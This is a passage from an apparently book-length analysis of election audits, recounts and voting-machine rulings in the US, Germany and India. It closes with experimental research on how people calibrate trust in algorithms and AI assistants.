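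The Wellington scanners had not jammed or reported a fault, so the wrong winners could have taken office if nobody had counted the paper ballots. A traditional audit is therefore worth doing even if it has no risk limit. But the Wellington audit found the error only after officials had announced the results, and they needed a court's help to correct them. Georgia now conducts its risk-limiting audits before officials certify the results as final, which should make corrections easier.

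### Paper that can serve as evidence

In 2006, Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed software independence, the principle that a software fault must not be able to change the result undetectably. They also defined a stronger version, in which officials can correct a detected change without rerunning the election.

Scanners that read hand-marked ballots meet the stronger standard as long as officials keep the paper safe. Ballot-marking devices don't, because if a voter misses a misprint, there is no correct record to count. They meet the weaker standard only if an error counts as detectable when a voter can see it but can't prove it to anyone else.

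In a 2012 article, *Evidence-Based Elections*, Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner argued that officials should have to produce convincing evidence that the reported winner won. Under the older approach, a state certifies its voting machines, follows its procedures and expects the public to accept the results unless someone proves them wrong. British courts treated the Post Office's Horizon system in much the same way.

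Stark and Wagner proposed combining a software-independent voting system with two audits. In a compliance audit, officials check the seals, the custody records and the number of ballots to establish that the paper is complete and unaltered. Then they conduct a risk-limiting audit of the paper. If the evidence is insufficient at any point, officials should say so instead of declaring a winner. Appel and Stark (2020) similarly call for a trustworthy paper trail before auditing.

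Stark and Wagner also thought that states could then relax the testing and certification of voting equipment, because audits would correct whatever the tests missed. That goes too far for ballot-marking devices, because an audit can't recover votes from ballots with the wrong choices on them. Better testing could have caught the misprint in Northampton County before anyone voted. Even with hand-marked ballots, a county would presumably rather fix a scanner before the election than count half a million ballots afterward.

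Their order of work matters, because a random sample of ballots that misrecord voters' choices can't confirm who won. If marking devices had switched 2 percent of the votes in the example and nobody had noticed, all 156 sampled ballots would still match the machine's records, and so would the other 499,844. Verified Voting's *The Role of Risk-Limiting Audits in Evidence-Based Elections* says that these audits can't determine whether voters verified their ballots or whether someone hacked the system. *Auditing Elections* calls an audit "security theater" if it relies on an untrustworthy paper trail, an electronic record, or a record that voters had no chance to check.

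Georgia's voters can check their printouts, but most barely look at them. The state's audits still seem useful, since they can find scanners that miscounted and codes that don't match the printed words. An audit shows only who won according to the printouts, so an official who announces that it has proved who won is claiming more than the evidence supports.

### Wisconsin's late audits

Wisconsin law requires an audit of every type of electronic voting equipment after each November general election in an even-numbered year. The state's Government Accountability Board was responsible for these audits from 2008. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Government Accountability Board* (2014) found that the Board's staff did not complete the audits for November 2008, 2010 and 2012 until October 2013. The staff's procedures required each audit to be finished within two weeks of certification,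 which was due by December 1, so the 2008 audit was almost five years late.

The staff had local election officials do the hand counts, then reviewed and analyzed the results, so the delay may have been mostly in the analysis. It still mattered, because by October 2013 the 22-month period for keeping ballots had run out for both the 2008 and 2010 elections. Local officials could legally have destroyed the ballots by then, so nobody could have relied on having them to investigate a suspicious result.

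Local officials did not do all of the required counts in 2008 and 2010. In 2008, they audited 42 of the required 50 reporting units (wards or groups of wards) and did not audit one model of equipment at all. In 2010, they audited 46 of the required 50. In 2012, they audited 109, more than the required 100. The procedures also called for auditing at least five units for each model, but officials audited fewer than that for eight models in 2008 and 2010.

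The Audit Bureau says the staff delegated the counting to save travel and other costs and to leave time for other duties, but it gives no reason for the years of delay. The agency had a heavy workload, including recall elections in 2011 and 2012 and a statewide recount, and nearly two-thirds of its positions were temporary. Staff blamed this kind of workload for other unfinished tasks, so it is a plausible reason for the delay too. But the law set no deadline, and for four years the staff did not update the board on the audits in an open meeting. The Audit Bureau also warned that it could not see all of the agency's records.

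The audits would have been weak even if they had been on time. They were supposed to establish that equipment made no more than one error per 500,000 ballots. By the rule of three that Lijo used for AI drafts, 95 percent confidence in that rate requires about 1.5 million ballots without an error. Fifty reporting units with 1,000 ballots each would provide only 50,000. The board reported that no equipment exceeded the limit, but its sample could have ruled out only error rates many times higher.

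The instructions also required auditors to count a badly marked ballot, such as one where the voter had circled a name instead of filling in the bubble, as the machine should have counted it. The Audit Bureau pointed out that there were no definitive criteria for this, so auditors could have mistaken machine errors for voter errors. Under the procedures, the work was complete when the hand count matched the machine's total. That rule encourages automation bias, because auditors whose count is one vote off have a reason to recount until they agree with the machine and then stop.

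*Risk-Limiting Audits*, a paper from about 2019 by the advocacy group Wisconsin Election Integrity, argued that local officials who spot-checked machines had no specific plan for what to do if they found a serious miscount. State law required remedial action when equipment exceeded the error limit, but repairing a scanner doesn't establish who won the election.

### Georgia's audits

In 2020, Georgia officials audited the presidential race by counting all of its roughly five million ballots by hand. Joe Biden led by about a quarter of a percentage point. At that margin, comparing individual ballots with their machine records would have required a sample of about 2,500 ballots, but Georgia's system did not allow this. Ballot polling would have required nearly a million, so a full count was a reasonable choice.

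The hand tally confirmed that Biden had won. Staff also found more than 5,000 ballots in four counties that were missing from the original totals. Staff in one county had never scanned the missing ballots, and staff in another had not uploaded a memory card. These errors were too small to change the winner, but errors of this kind give no warning, and officials find them only when someone compares the paper ballots with the count.

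Two years later, Georgia law required an audit of only one race and let the secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, choose which. He chose his own. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2022) reported that his 9.3-point win was the widest margin in any statewide race, and that he declined to audit the much closer race for the U.S. Senate. Auditing a race with a wide margin takes less work, and a sound count in one race is some evidence that the scanners worked in the others. But a sound count in one race can't rule out an error specific to the Senate race, like the one that mixed up the contests in Wellington.

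The state has since expanded its audits. County officials audited two races for the first time after the May 2026 primary, with a 5 percent risk limit, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026). A law from the 2026 special session then added several federal and statewide races to the audits. Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws* says the law allows a risk limit of up to 6 percent in 2026 and up to 5 percent from 2028.

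In November 2026, Georgia audited 20 contests, including all 14 congressional races. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reported that staff counted 1,050,204 ballots in 600 batches, again with a 5 percent risk limit. Some ballots contained more than one audited contest, so staff made 1,539,171 comparisons. About 300 didn't match. Officials said this was within the expected error for a hand tally, which is plausible, since people counting a million ballots will sometimes miscount.

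The match rate of 99.98 percent is reassuring, but it can't by itself confirm who won a contest. Errors in 0.02 percent of the votes couldn't change a race with a margin of five points, though they might decide one with a margin of 20 votes. The result of a risk-limiting audit depends on how large the discrepancies are compared with the margin and on which candidate they favor.

Georgia also audits ballot images, which covers many more contests. After the May primary, it analyzed digital images of all 2,081,900 ballot cards and found 159 discrepancies. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026) says that this confirmed all 1,785 contests. An image audit is useful for small local races that a statewide sample never reaches. But images are electronic records, and if software altered both an image and the recorded vote, the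 two would still match. Comparing a random sample of images with the paper ballots would make the audit much stronger.

### Texas's first statewide audit

Texas passed its requirement for statewide risk-limiting audits in 2021 and spent five years preparing with smaller trials. The first audit began in November 2026 and covered the U.S. Senate race, in which Democrat James Talarico beat Republican Ken Paxton by about 12 percentage points (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). If the sampled ballots don't support the result strongly enough, officials can examine more and may eventually order a full hand count.

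All Texas counties must take part, but a 12-point margin requires little counting. By the formulas above, individual comparison would take about 52 ballots statewide and ballot polling about 420. With 254 counties, most of the effort goes into preparing the manifests and retrieving the ballots rather than reading them.

A small random sample can confirm the winner of a race with a wide margin. If a Senate race with a 12-point margin had really been a tie, at least 6 percent of the machine records would have been wrong, and a random sample would show it quickly. Choosing the ballots by dice roll keeps anyone from steering the sample toward correctly recorded ones. Two conservative commentators objected to the small sample. Lara Logan called the audit "worse than useless" and wanted a hand count of every ballot, and Joe Oltmann said that a dice roll is not an audit. A full count could find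 small errors that a sample misses, but these would not change the winner.

Logan also wanted officials to verify that the people who voted were eligible. A hand count of every ballot wouldn't establish that either, because ballots don't show who cast them.

The counties also conducted their older partial hand counts. According to *Texas Secretary of State Initiates Two Audits of the Nov. 3 Election* (2026), an announcement reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror, these covered the Senate race, the race for chief justice of the Texas Supreme Court, and one race that each county chose. Counting several contests in the same polling places can expose faults that a risk-limiting audit of a single race would miss.

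### Are institutions checking less?

Fewer than 25 states required audits of machine-counted votes in 2008, and all but Nebraska do today. This is the opposite of what we would expect if institutions checked less as machines built up a good record. Some requirements have also become stricter. Colorado conducted the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017, and Georgia and Texas have since made such audits mandatory.

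Only seven states require risk-limiting audits. According to MIT Election Lab, Ohio, Oregon and Washington let election officials choose between a risk-limiting audit and a traditional one. Mississippi requires only a procedural audit, and Indiana and Michigan allow a procedural audit in place of a vote count under certain circumstances. Texas officials say that 16 other states conduct audits similar to theirs, but that figure probably includes states where the audits are optional or experimental.

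The number of ballots officials examined is better evidence than the number of laws, but harder to find. Georgia has audited every November general election since 2020. Its audits covered about five million ballots in 2020, more than 231,000 in 2022 and just over a million in 2026. The 2020 race was very close, and no state would count five million ballots to check a nine-point win, so the drop after 2020 does not necessarily show complacency following a successful audit. The 2026 audit covered many more contests than the 2022 audit because the law had changed, after six years of political argument over Georgia's elections.

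Wisconsin's record supports the idea that institutions neglect checks, but not that they gradually lose interest. The November 2008 general election was the first under the Government Accountability Board, and its audit was the most delayed of the three. The number of units that local officials examined then rose from 42 to 46 to 109. Checking seems to have been poor from the start, as it was among many voters who had printouts to check.

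None of this shows what would happen after a long quiet period, because American elections haven't had one. Researchers could learn more from counties whose machines have given no trouble for 20 years. They would need to know how many ballots each county examined after every election, how soon it finished, and whether it ever did more than the law required. Officials can lose interest in audits and still meet the legal minimum, because they have to count 1 percent of the ballots regardless.

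## Recount rights and what recounts have found

A candidate who has just lost by 300 votes has more reason to look for errors than an election office that only has to complete its required audit. Recount laws let such candidates demand a second count, so a recount often starts with someone who hopes to find an error. The laws usually limit that right to close contests, and they differ on who can request a recount and what it costs.

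### Who can ask, and who pays

Greene (2026), in *How Do Election Recounts Work*, counts 26 states, plus Washington, D.C., that automatically recount close results. In 41 states and D.C., someone can request a recount. Otis and Williams (2026), in *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2025*, count 27 states with automatic recounts, but seven of those recount automatically only when there is an exact tie. Their report comes from FairVote, a group that campaigns for changes to election law.

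The table shows how four states treat a race for Congress.

| State | Who starts the recount | Margin | Who pays | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Automatic | 0.5 points or less | The public | Machines rescan the ballots. At 0.25 points or less, people then read those on which the machine saw no vote or too many |
| Minnesota | Losing candidate | Under 0.25 points for a publicly funded recount | The public, or the candidate if the margin is wider | People read every ballot |
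| Wisconsin | Losing candidate | 1 point or less | The public up to 0.25 points, otherwise the candidate | Local officials usually choose |
| California | Any voter | No limit | The voter, with a refund if the winner changes | The voter chooses |

After the 2016 presidential election, Jill Stein of the Green Party, who had won about 1 percent of Wisconsin's vote, requested a statewide recount and paid roughly $2 million for it. Donald Trump's lead of more than 22,000 votes grew by 131. The legislature then restricted requests to candidates who trail the winner by one percentage point or less, which excludes almost every minor-party candidate. Trump qualified in 2020, when he trailed Joe Biden by 0.6 points. His campaign paid about $3 million to recount two counties, and Biden gained votes, according to FairVote's *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2023*.

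Charging candidates for recounts discourages hopeless requests, but it also makes the right to a recount depend on money. A candidate for county commissioner may have a better case than a presidential candidate but be unable to pay. Many states return the fee only if the recount changes the winner, so a candidate who exposes a serious error that is not quite large enough to do so still has to pay.

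FairVote reports that Hawaii introduced automatic recounts for margins within 0.25 percentage points, and Arizona raised its automatic threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 points. Michigan, by contrast, barred recounts based only on allegations of fraud and made petitioners pay more when the margin is very large.

In Pennsylvania, voters have to petition for a recount of a state legislative race. Walker (2026), in *Razor-close Pennsylvania state House election may be heading to a recount*, reported that voters had petitioned for one in a Lancaster County district where the Democrat led by 28 votes. It could be the first full recount of a legislative race there in decades. In Florida, a lead that small would have triggered an automatic recount.

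Recount requests also have short deadlines. A losing candidate in Wisconsin has three business days to file after the last county reports its official results, or one in a presidential race. A Californian has five days after the official count ends. That is enough time to notice a close margin but not to investigate how the county handled its ballots.

Recounts can also run out of time. In Florida's 2018 recounts, Palm Beach County's old machines overheated and the county missed the deadline. Broward County submitted its new totals two minutes late. Hillsborough County finished on time, but its machine recount included 846 fewer votes than its first count. All three counties kept their original results.

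### Reading the ballots or scanning them again

Verified Voting's *Recount Law Database* sorts states by how they recount ballots. Some states require a hand count, some require only "retabulation" (usually another run through a scanner), and some require a mixture. Others leave the choice to officials or to whoever asked for the recount.

A second scan can find ballots that nobody scanned the first time, or a memory card that nobody uploaded. It is much less likely to find a fault in the scanner's settings, because a scanner with the same settings will make the same mistake. If a scanner can't read a name that the voter circled, it won't read it on a second pass either, but a person can see what the voter meant.

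That is probably why hand recounts tend to change more votes. FairVote found that 78 percent of the candidates and ballot-measure positions in the recounts it studied gained votes. On average, the winner's total rose by 0.08 percent and the runner-up's by 0.07 percent. The report gives these figures as percentage points, but they seem to be growth in each total. In a race with a million votes on each side, the winner would gain 800 votes and the runner-up 700.

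If 1,500 newly readable votes were each equally likely to go to either candidate, the margin would usually move by fewer than 80 votes. A shift of several hundred therefore suggests a cause other than chance. Perhaps people who mark ballots oddly lean toward one party, or officials left out a batch.

### Statewide recounts since 2000

Otis and Williams found 37 completed recounts among the 7,437 statewide general elections held from 2000 to 2025. Three of them changed the winner.

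| Contest | Lead before the recount | Final lead | Shift in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington governor, 2004 | Republican by 261 | Democrat by 129 | 390 votes |
| Vermont auditor, 2006 | Republican by 137 | Democrat by 102 | 239 votes |
| Minnesota U.S. senator, 2008 | Republican by 215 | Democrat by 225 | 440 votes |

Human mistakes caused much of these shifts. In Vermont, most of the change came from places that had misrecorded hand counts on election night. In Washington, King County found it had wrongly rejected several hundred absentee ballots. The Minnesota recount itself put Al Franken ahead by only 49 votes, and the rest of his lead came from absentee ballots that officials had wrongly rejected and later opened. These cases are a reason to recount close elections, but they are not evidence that scanners often misread properly marked ballots.

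Recounts may have become rarer as scanners built up a record. In an earlier edition, *Statewide Election Recounts, 2000-2015*, Richie and Smith (2016) counted 27 recounts in 4,687 elections, or one in 174. Subtracting those from the latest edition's totals leaves ten recounts in 2,750 later elections, or one in 275. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 16.

This apparently large fall is not good evidence of a decline, because there were so few recounts. The later period had 37 percent of all the elections, so if the recount rate never changed, each of the 37 recounts had a 37 percent chance of falling in it. The later period would then have ten or fewer recounts about one time in seven. The evidence is weaker still in FairVote's 2023 edition, which counts 36 recounts in 6,929 elections, nine of them among the later period's 2,242 elections. Chance would produce nine or fewer more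 than one time in five.

A real decline in recounts wouldn't necessarily be due to complacency either. States recount when elections are close, so a run of lopsided races would also reduce the number of recounts. To test for complacency, researchers would need to know what share of losing candidates who could have asked for a recount decided not to, and whether that share grew. FairVote's totals don't include this.

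The average shift has, if anything, grown. It was 282 votes in the edition covering recounts through 2015 and 536 in the edition through 2025, which implies an average of about 1,200 for the ten later recounts. One or two unusual recounts or corrections to the older data could explain the increase, but the figures don't support the idea that there is now less for recounts to find.

### Recounts after the November 2026 elections

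Republicans lost two U.S. House seats in November by a little over 300 votes each, and both incumbents asked for recounts. In North Carolina, Virginia Foxx trailed by 335 votes (Focal News, *Foxx Seeks Recount in NC-5 After 335-Vote Loss to Hubbard*, 2026). The recount reduced the margin to 330 votes, and she conceded (McMorris, *Virginia Foxx Concedes to Chuck Hubbard After Recount*, 2026).

In Minnesota's 1st District, Brad Finstad trailed Jake Johnson by 324 votes before the recount. Officials in 21 counties recounted more than 325,000 ballots by hand in four days. MPR News' *Jake Johnson gives Democrats 260th U.S. House seat* (2026) put the new margin at 317, with 152 challenged ballots still to go before a state board. Even if all 152 had been counted for Johnson and the board gave every one to Finstad, Johnson would still win by 13.

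The mandatory recount of Arizona's closest legislative race also confirmed the winner, according to Focal News' *Judge Unseals Recount Results in Arizona's Closest 2026 Legislative Race* (2026).

In Kansas, the Libertarian candidate for the U.S. Senate requested a recount of 60 precincts in a race the Democrat had won by more than 60,000 votes. The recount cost $47,500 and added two votes to the winner's total. Scott Schwab, the secretary of state, called it "probably a waste of time and money", as Carpenter (2026) reported in *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals*. The state also audited its close races. In three statewide contests with about 1.1 million voters, the audits changed fewer than 100 votes, and the state's elections director attributed every discrepancy to voters marking their ballots badly.

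### The missing ballots in Toledo

One result did change. In Ohio's 44th House District, Republican Edward Schimmel beat Democrat David Fournier by 40 votes in the certified count, close enough for an automatic recount. Then Lucas County, which includes Toledo, announced that it had left 2,567 ballots out of its totals. Adding them put Fournier ahead by 312 votes.

The ballots came from the first two days of early voting. ABC News' *Recount nearing completion in Ohio county* (2026) explains that staff had to rebuild the election database to fix a configuration problem with some ballots. They saved the results from those two days on external storage devices, restored the system, and forgot to import the saved results. The paper ballots were in secure storage the whole time. This was a silent error, because the totals in a database missing two days of results are still consistent with each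 other.

It isn't clear who first noticed the omission. According to ABC News' *Ohio county discovers results from over 2,500 ballots that went uncounted* (2026), workers discovered it while verifying their absentee reports and confirmed it as they prepared for the recount. In Mock's *Recount confirms win for Ohio Democrat who flipped state House seat* (2026), however, Fournier's wife said she had spotted a mismatch between the state's early-voting data and the county's certified results and reported it to the board. Both accounts could be true. If hers is right, the person who caught the error had a strong interest in the result and access to a second set of numbers.

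Lucas County should have caught the error before certification by comparing the number of ballots counted with the number of people who voted. Staff, directors and board members all had a chance to do this. In *Lucas County missed more than 2,500 ballots* (Evans, 2026), the head of the League of Women Voters of Ohio said many people should have noticed that the numbers didn't add up. Each may have assumed that someone else had checked, but the county's independent review had not yet established why nobody did.

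Evans also wrote that the county's post-election audit apparently didn't catch the error. That may be unfair, because the audit was still under way when the county announced its mistake.

Fournier's new lead exceeded Ohio's half-point limit for automatic recounts, but the secretary of state, Frank LaRose, ordered the recount anyway. It confirmed Fournier's win on December 4.

This case suggests that a race can fall outside the recount limit and still have the wrong winner. The missing ballots moved the margin by 352 votes. If Schimmel had led by 320, Ohio law would not have required a recount, yet the missing ballots would still have made Fournier the winner. County staff or Fournier's wife might have found the mistake anyway, but they would have had less reason to look.

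### Are most recounts a waste?

FairVote thinks recounts of lopsided races do harm, because they suggest that a clear result is in doubt. In 2022, a candidate for governor of Nevada paid $190,000 for a recount of a primary he had lost by 11 points. Tina Peters, who lost a Colorado primary by 14 points, paid $256,000 for a recount and gained 13 votes. Otis and Williams would make recounts automatic when the margin is within 0.1 points and forbid requests when it is more than 1 point. The 2023 edition of the report had proposed a limit of 5 points for requests.

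The reversal rate depends on which elections are included. Three reversals in 7,437 elections is about 0.04 percent, while three in 37 recounts is 8 percent. By FairVote's count, 15 of the 36 recounts to 2023 had margins within 0.1 percentage points, and all three reversals were among those 15, a rate of one in five. With so few cases, the true rate for races this close could be anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent, but even 4 percent would justify a few days of counting to make sure the right person becomes governor.

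FairVote's argument is stronger for the other 21 recounts, none of which changed the winner. A recount that corrects ordinary mistakes moves the margin by an average of 0.03 percent of the vote, so it will almost never overturn a lead of half a percentage point.

Even so, a threshold of 0.1 points is slightly too narrow. Vermont's recount moved the margin by 0.11 points, so a similar shift could reverse a result just outside the proposed threshold. Small elections need an even wider threshold because recounts tend to shift their results by a larger percentage. Richie and Smith found an average shift of 0.016 percent in recounts with more than two million votes and 0.039 percent in those with fewer than one million. In the Ohio district, the shift was more than half a percent of the vote. FairVote studied only statewide contests, so its threshold shouldn't be applied to a state House seat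 or a village council.

Arizona's 2022 recount in the race for attorney general cut the winner's lead from 511 votes to 280, mostly because Pinal County had left about 500 votes out of its original count. FairVote also says that neither of the state's two statewide recounts that year led to a meaningful change. The winner stayed the same, but a correction that removes nearly half of a lead seems meaningful.

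A more basic objection is that recounts of close races reveal little about the contests nobody recounts. Recount thresholds are based on the assumption that errors are small and fall on both sides, so that only a narrow lead is at risk. But a misprogrammed scanner or a deliberate attack can give the wrong candidate a comfortable lead. Suppose a race with 500,000 ballots is really tied and the state recounts any race within half a point, or 2,500 votes. An attacker can avoid a recount by switching 1,251 votes from one candidate to the other, which creates a lead of 2,502.

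A clean record in 37 recounts also doesn't rule out rare but serious faults. If one statewide election in 100 had a serious fault, there would be about a 69 percent chance that none of the 37 did. The evidence is somewhat stronger than this suggests, because each statewide recount covers dozens of counties that set up their own equipment. Scanners are also probably no more or less likely to misread a ballot when the race is close, so the small shifts in these recounts are good evidence that scanners rarely misread ordinary ballots.

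The critics are right that recounting a landslide because a candidate asks for it is a poor way to look for errors, but the count still needs checking. Random-sample audits check it with much less work. Recounts are for contests so close that a handful of votes matters and a small sample can't show who won.

Wisconsin's 2017 law prevents recounts like the one Stein paid for, a drawback its supporters probably didn't consider. Stein had no chance of winning, but her recount gave researchers one of their best sets of data on how accurately people and machines count.

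### How accurately people count

People can also make mistakes when they recount ballots by hand. In a study published in 2012 as *Post-Election Auditing*, Stephen Goggin, Michael Byrne and Juan Gilbert had small groups count ballots from a mock election. Some groups used "read and mark", in which one person reads each vote aloud and others record it on a tally sheet. Others used "sort and stack", in which they sort the ballots into a pile for each candidate and count each pile. The error rate was about 0.5 percent for read and mark and about 2 percent for sort and stack.

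Either figure is far larger than the margins in the reversed elections. In a race with 325,000 ballots, 2 percent is 6,500. The effect on the result depends on whether the errors favor one side. If each of the 6,500 moved the margin by one vote in a random direction, the typical net shift would be about 80 votes, and a shift of seven or fewer would happen about 7 percent of the time. The Minnesota recount shifted the margin by seven, which suggests, though from one case, that the counters there did better than the sort-and-stack groups.

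Election workers have advantages that laboratory volunteers lack. They usually count in small batches, with observers from both parties watching every ballot, and they can compare their total with the machine's. This comparison has the same drawback as in Wisconsin's audits, because workers may stop recounting once their total matches.

Recounts test counting methods on real ballots. In *Learning from Recounts* (2018), Stephen Ansolabehere, Barry Burden, Kenneth Mayer and Charles Stewart compared the original counts with the recounts in two Wisconsin elections, the 2011 state supreme court race and the 2016 presidential race. Some towns had originally counted by hand and others with scanners. On average, the scanner totals were closer to the recount totals. Ansolabehere and Andrew Reeves had earlier found the same pattern in New Hampshire recounts going back to 1946.

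Towns that count by hand are mostly small and rural, so they may differ from towns with scanners in other ways. The recount is also an imperfect standard, because the people who do it make mistakes too. But these problems don't seem likely to reverse the finding. As with Mackworth's clock, the reason for it is that people get worse at dull work, such as tallying thousands of ballots.

This is a good argument against replacing scanners with a hand count on election night, but not against hand recounts. Scanners and people make different kinds of mistakes, so each can catch errors that the other misses. When a careful hand recount follows the scanner count, officials can look again at every batch where the two disagree. Vermont in 2006 shows the risk of relying on a single count by tired people late at night.

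### Germany and the right to understand the count

In Germany, the argument was about whether ordinary citizens could check a count at all. About two million people voted on computers in the 2005 federal election. The machines, made by the Dutch company Nedap, stored votes in memory and printed no paper ballot. Joachim Wiesner, a political scientist, and his son Ulrich challenged the use of the machines.

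The Federal Constitutional Court ruled for them in March 2009. It read the constitution as requiring elections to be public, and held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without expert knowledge. Certified machines and official tests of sample devices were not enough, because citizens would have to trust the experts who tested them. The court found no evidence that the machines had miscounted, so it let the election stand.

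The court said a voting machine could still be acceptable if it also recorded votes in another form that people could check, such as paper. But Germany went back to paper ballots that poll workers count by hand in public.

This standard is strong because it doesn't depend on a machine's track record. A hundred elections without a known error would not have helped Nedap, because the question was whether voters could have discovered an error. An institution bound by this standard can't stop checking just because nothing has gone wrong. Georgia's barcodes would have trouble meeting it because voters can't read them.

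How the standard applies to audits is less obvious. Anyone can watch officials roll dice and read ballots aloud, but understanding why 156 ballots are enough takes some statistics. Most citizens would have to trust someone else's explanation of the formula. A full hand count doesn't require that trust, which may be the best argument for offering one when a result is close. However, the Wisconsin data suggest that hand-counted totals may be less accurate.

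The right to watch a count also doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the result. A German voter can attend the count at only one of many thousands of polling places, so the right protects the national result only if enough people use it. The ruling didn't require anyone to attend.

### India's machines and a village in Haryana

India votes on electronic machines with printers attached. After the voter presses a button, a paper slip with the candidate's name and symbol appears behind a window for about seven seconds, then drops into a sealed box. In both state and parliamentary elections, officials count the slips from five randomly chosen polling stations in each state assembly constituency and compare them with the machines' totals.

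The Association for Democratic Reforms, a campaign group, asked the Supreme Court to order a count of every slip. In April 2024, the court refused. It thought a full count would take too long and introduce human error, and it saw no evidence of tampering. The Election Commission said officials had already compared more than 40 million slips with the machines' totals and had never found a vote transferred from one candidate to another.

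Whether checking five polling stations per assembly area is enough depends on how many stations a fault affects. Suppose a parliamentary seat contains seven assembly areas, so officials check 35 stations. A random sample of that size would miss the fault about 2.5 percent of the time if the machines had miscounted in a tenth of all stations, and about half the time if they had miscounted in one station in 50. Even the smaller fault could matter in a close race, and the sample doesn't grow as the margin shrinks.

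The court did create a new right for losing candidates. Within seven days of the result, those who finish second or third can ask for engineers to examine the memory chips in 5 percent of the machines in each assembly area. The candidates choose the machines and pay for the examination, but they get the money back if the engineers find tampering.

Letting the loser choose the machines is sensible, since a candidate may know which polling stations produced strange results. But the engineers work for the companies that made the machines, much as the engineer who vouched for Horizon in the British trials worked for Fujitsu, which made it. Also, only an expert can follow the examination of a chip. Counting the paper slips from the same machines would be easier for everyone to understand, and it would check the votes as well as the software.

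The November 2022 election for head of Buana Lakhu, a village in the northern state of Haryana, showed how useful a simple recount can be. Officials declared Kuldeep Singh the winner, but his opponent, Mohit Kumar, went to court. Press reports traced the dispute to one polling booth, where an official had apparently swapped the two candidates' totals.

An election tribunal ordered a recount of that booth in April 2025, but the state's high court overruled it. The Supreme Court then had all the machines brought to New Delhi, where one of its registrars recounted the votes in front of both sides and had the recount filmed. Kumar had 1,051 votes and Singh had 1,000. In August 2025 the court ordered officials to declare Kumar the winner.

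The registrar could correct the result because the machines apparently held the right numbers and a person had copied them wrongly. Rereading the machines would not have revealed votes they had stored incorrectly. A short recount was enough to find the mistake, but Kumar waited almost three years of a five-year term for it.

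## Surveys and experiments on losing and regaining confidence

A recount can settle who won an election without convincing the people who lost. Confidence is what people believe about a count, and reliability is how often the count is right. The public can lose trust in a reliable scanner because of a rumor, or trust a scanner for years despite an error nobody has noticed.

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with a system's performance. In their 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See used "overtrust" for trust beyond what a machine can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They also thought people should be able to trust one part of a system more than another. If a program is nearly always right about hotel bills but often wrong about foreign currency, a clerk who trusts it equally on both will check the wrong expense claims. *Beyond Predictions*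 (2025) adds that high trust is a poor goal in itself, because people who trust an AI system too much can do worse than either they or the system would alone.

If a survey finds that 95 percent of voters trust a count, that is good news only if the count deserves it.

### Giving up on a machine that errs

The best-known experiments on losing trust in a machine are about forecasting. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports experiments in which people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well past students had done. In the first of five experiments, 361 people saw how a statistical model performed on 15 practice cases, how they themselves performed, both, or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

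The model beat the human forecasters in all five experiments, and 83 percent of the people who watched both perform saw the model do better. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. In the first experiment, those who had seen its results rated their confidence in it at about 2.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.1 for those who hadn't. Seeing a human make larger errors usually didn't lower confidence in the human.

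The effect was weaker when the model was much better than people. The correlation between having seen both perform and rejecting the model was about 0.38 in the first experiment, but only about 0.15 in a larger experiment on airline traffic, where people's errors were nearly twice the model's. The experiments show that errors can drive people away from a machine, but not whether errors make people check it more carefully, because participants had no way to check individual predictions.

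Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the earlier result if people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust when they see mistakes.

People don't always stop trusting a machine after seeing it make a mistake. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, and it performed badly on the way for half of them. When a smoke alarm then went off, all 26 followed the robot.

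### Calibration needs feedback

Recent experiments with AI suggest that people can learn how far to trust a system if someone tells them when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

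When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants that were always right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and assistants that were always wrong did so 21 percent of the time. Without this feedback, the right assistants persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the wrong ones 48 percent, so people had not learned to tell good assistants from bad ones. People usually relied heavily on the assistant at first and relied on it less only after seeing evidence that it was wrong. In an experiment that compared AI with human advisers, people trusted the AI 83 percent of the time and the humans 65 percent.

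Voters are usually in the same position as the group without feedback. They see a total on election night but can't tell whether it is correct unless somebody checks the paper records. Besides catching errors, audits and recounts give the public most of its basis for deciding how much confidence a count deserves.

But feedback doesn't guarantee good calibration. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that failed at one, three or five of ten diagrams. Participants could then bid for a chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Their bids averaged 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

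Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate should have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on that rate. People therefore bid too little for the best tool, and their bids fell by only 6 cents when the tool's value fell by 20. Some may have doubted their ability to write instructions for it, which would explain the low bids but not why the error rate affected bids so little. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, although they might seem worse.

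### Winning trust back

Giving people some control over an algorithm is one of the more effective ways to get them to use it again. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), people learned that a model's predictions of students' test scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose the model, compared with 32 percent when they couldn't change its predictions.

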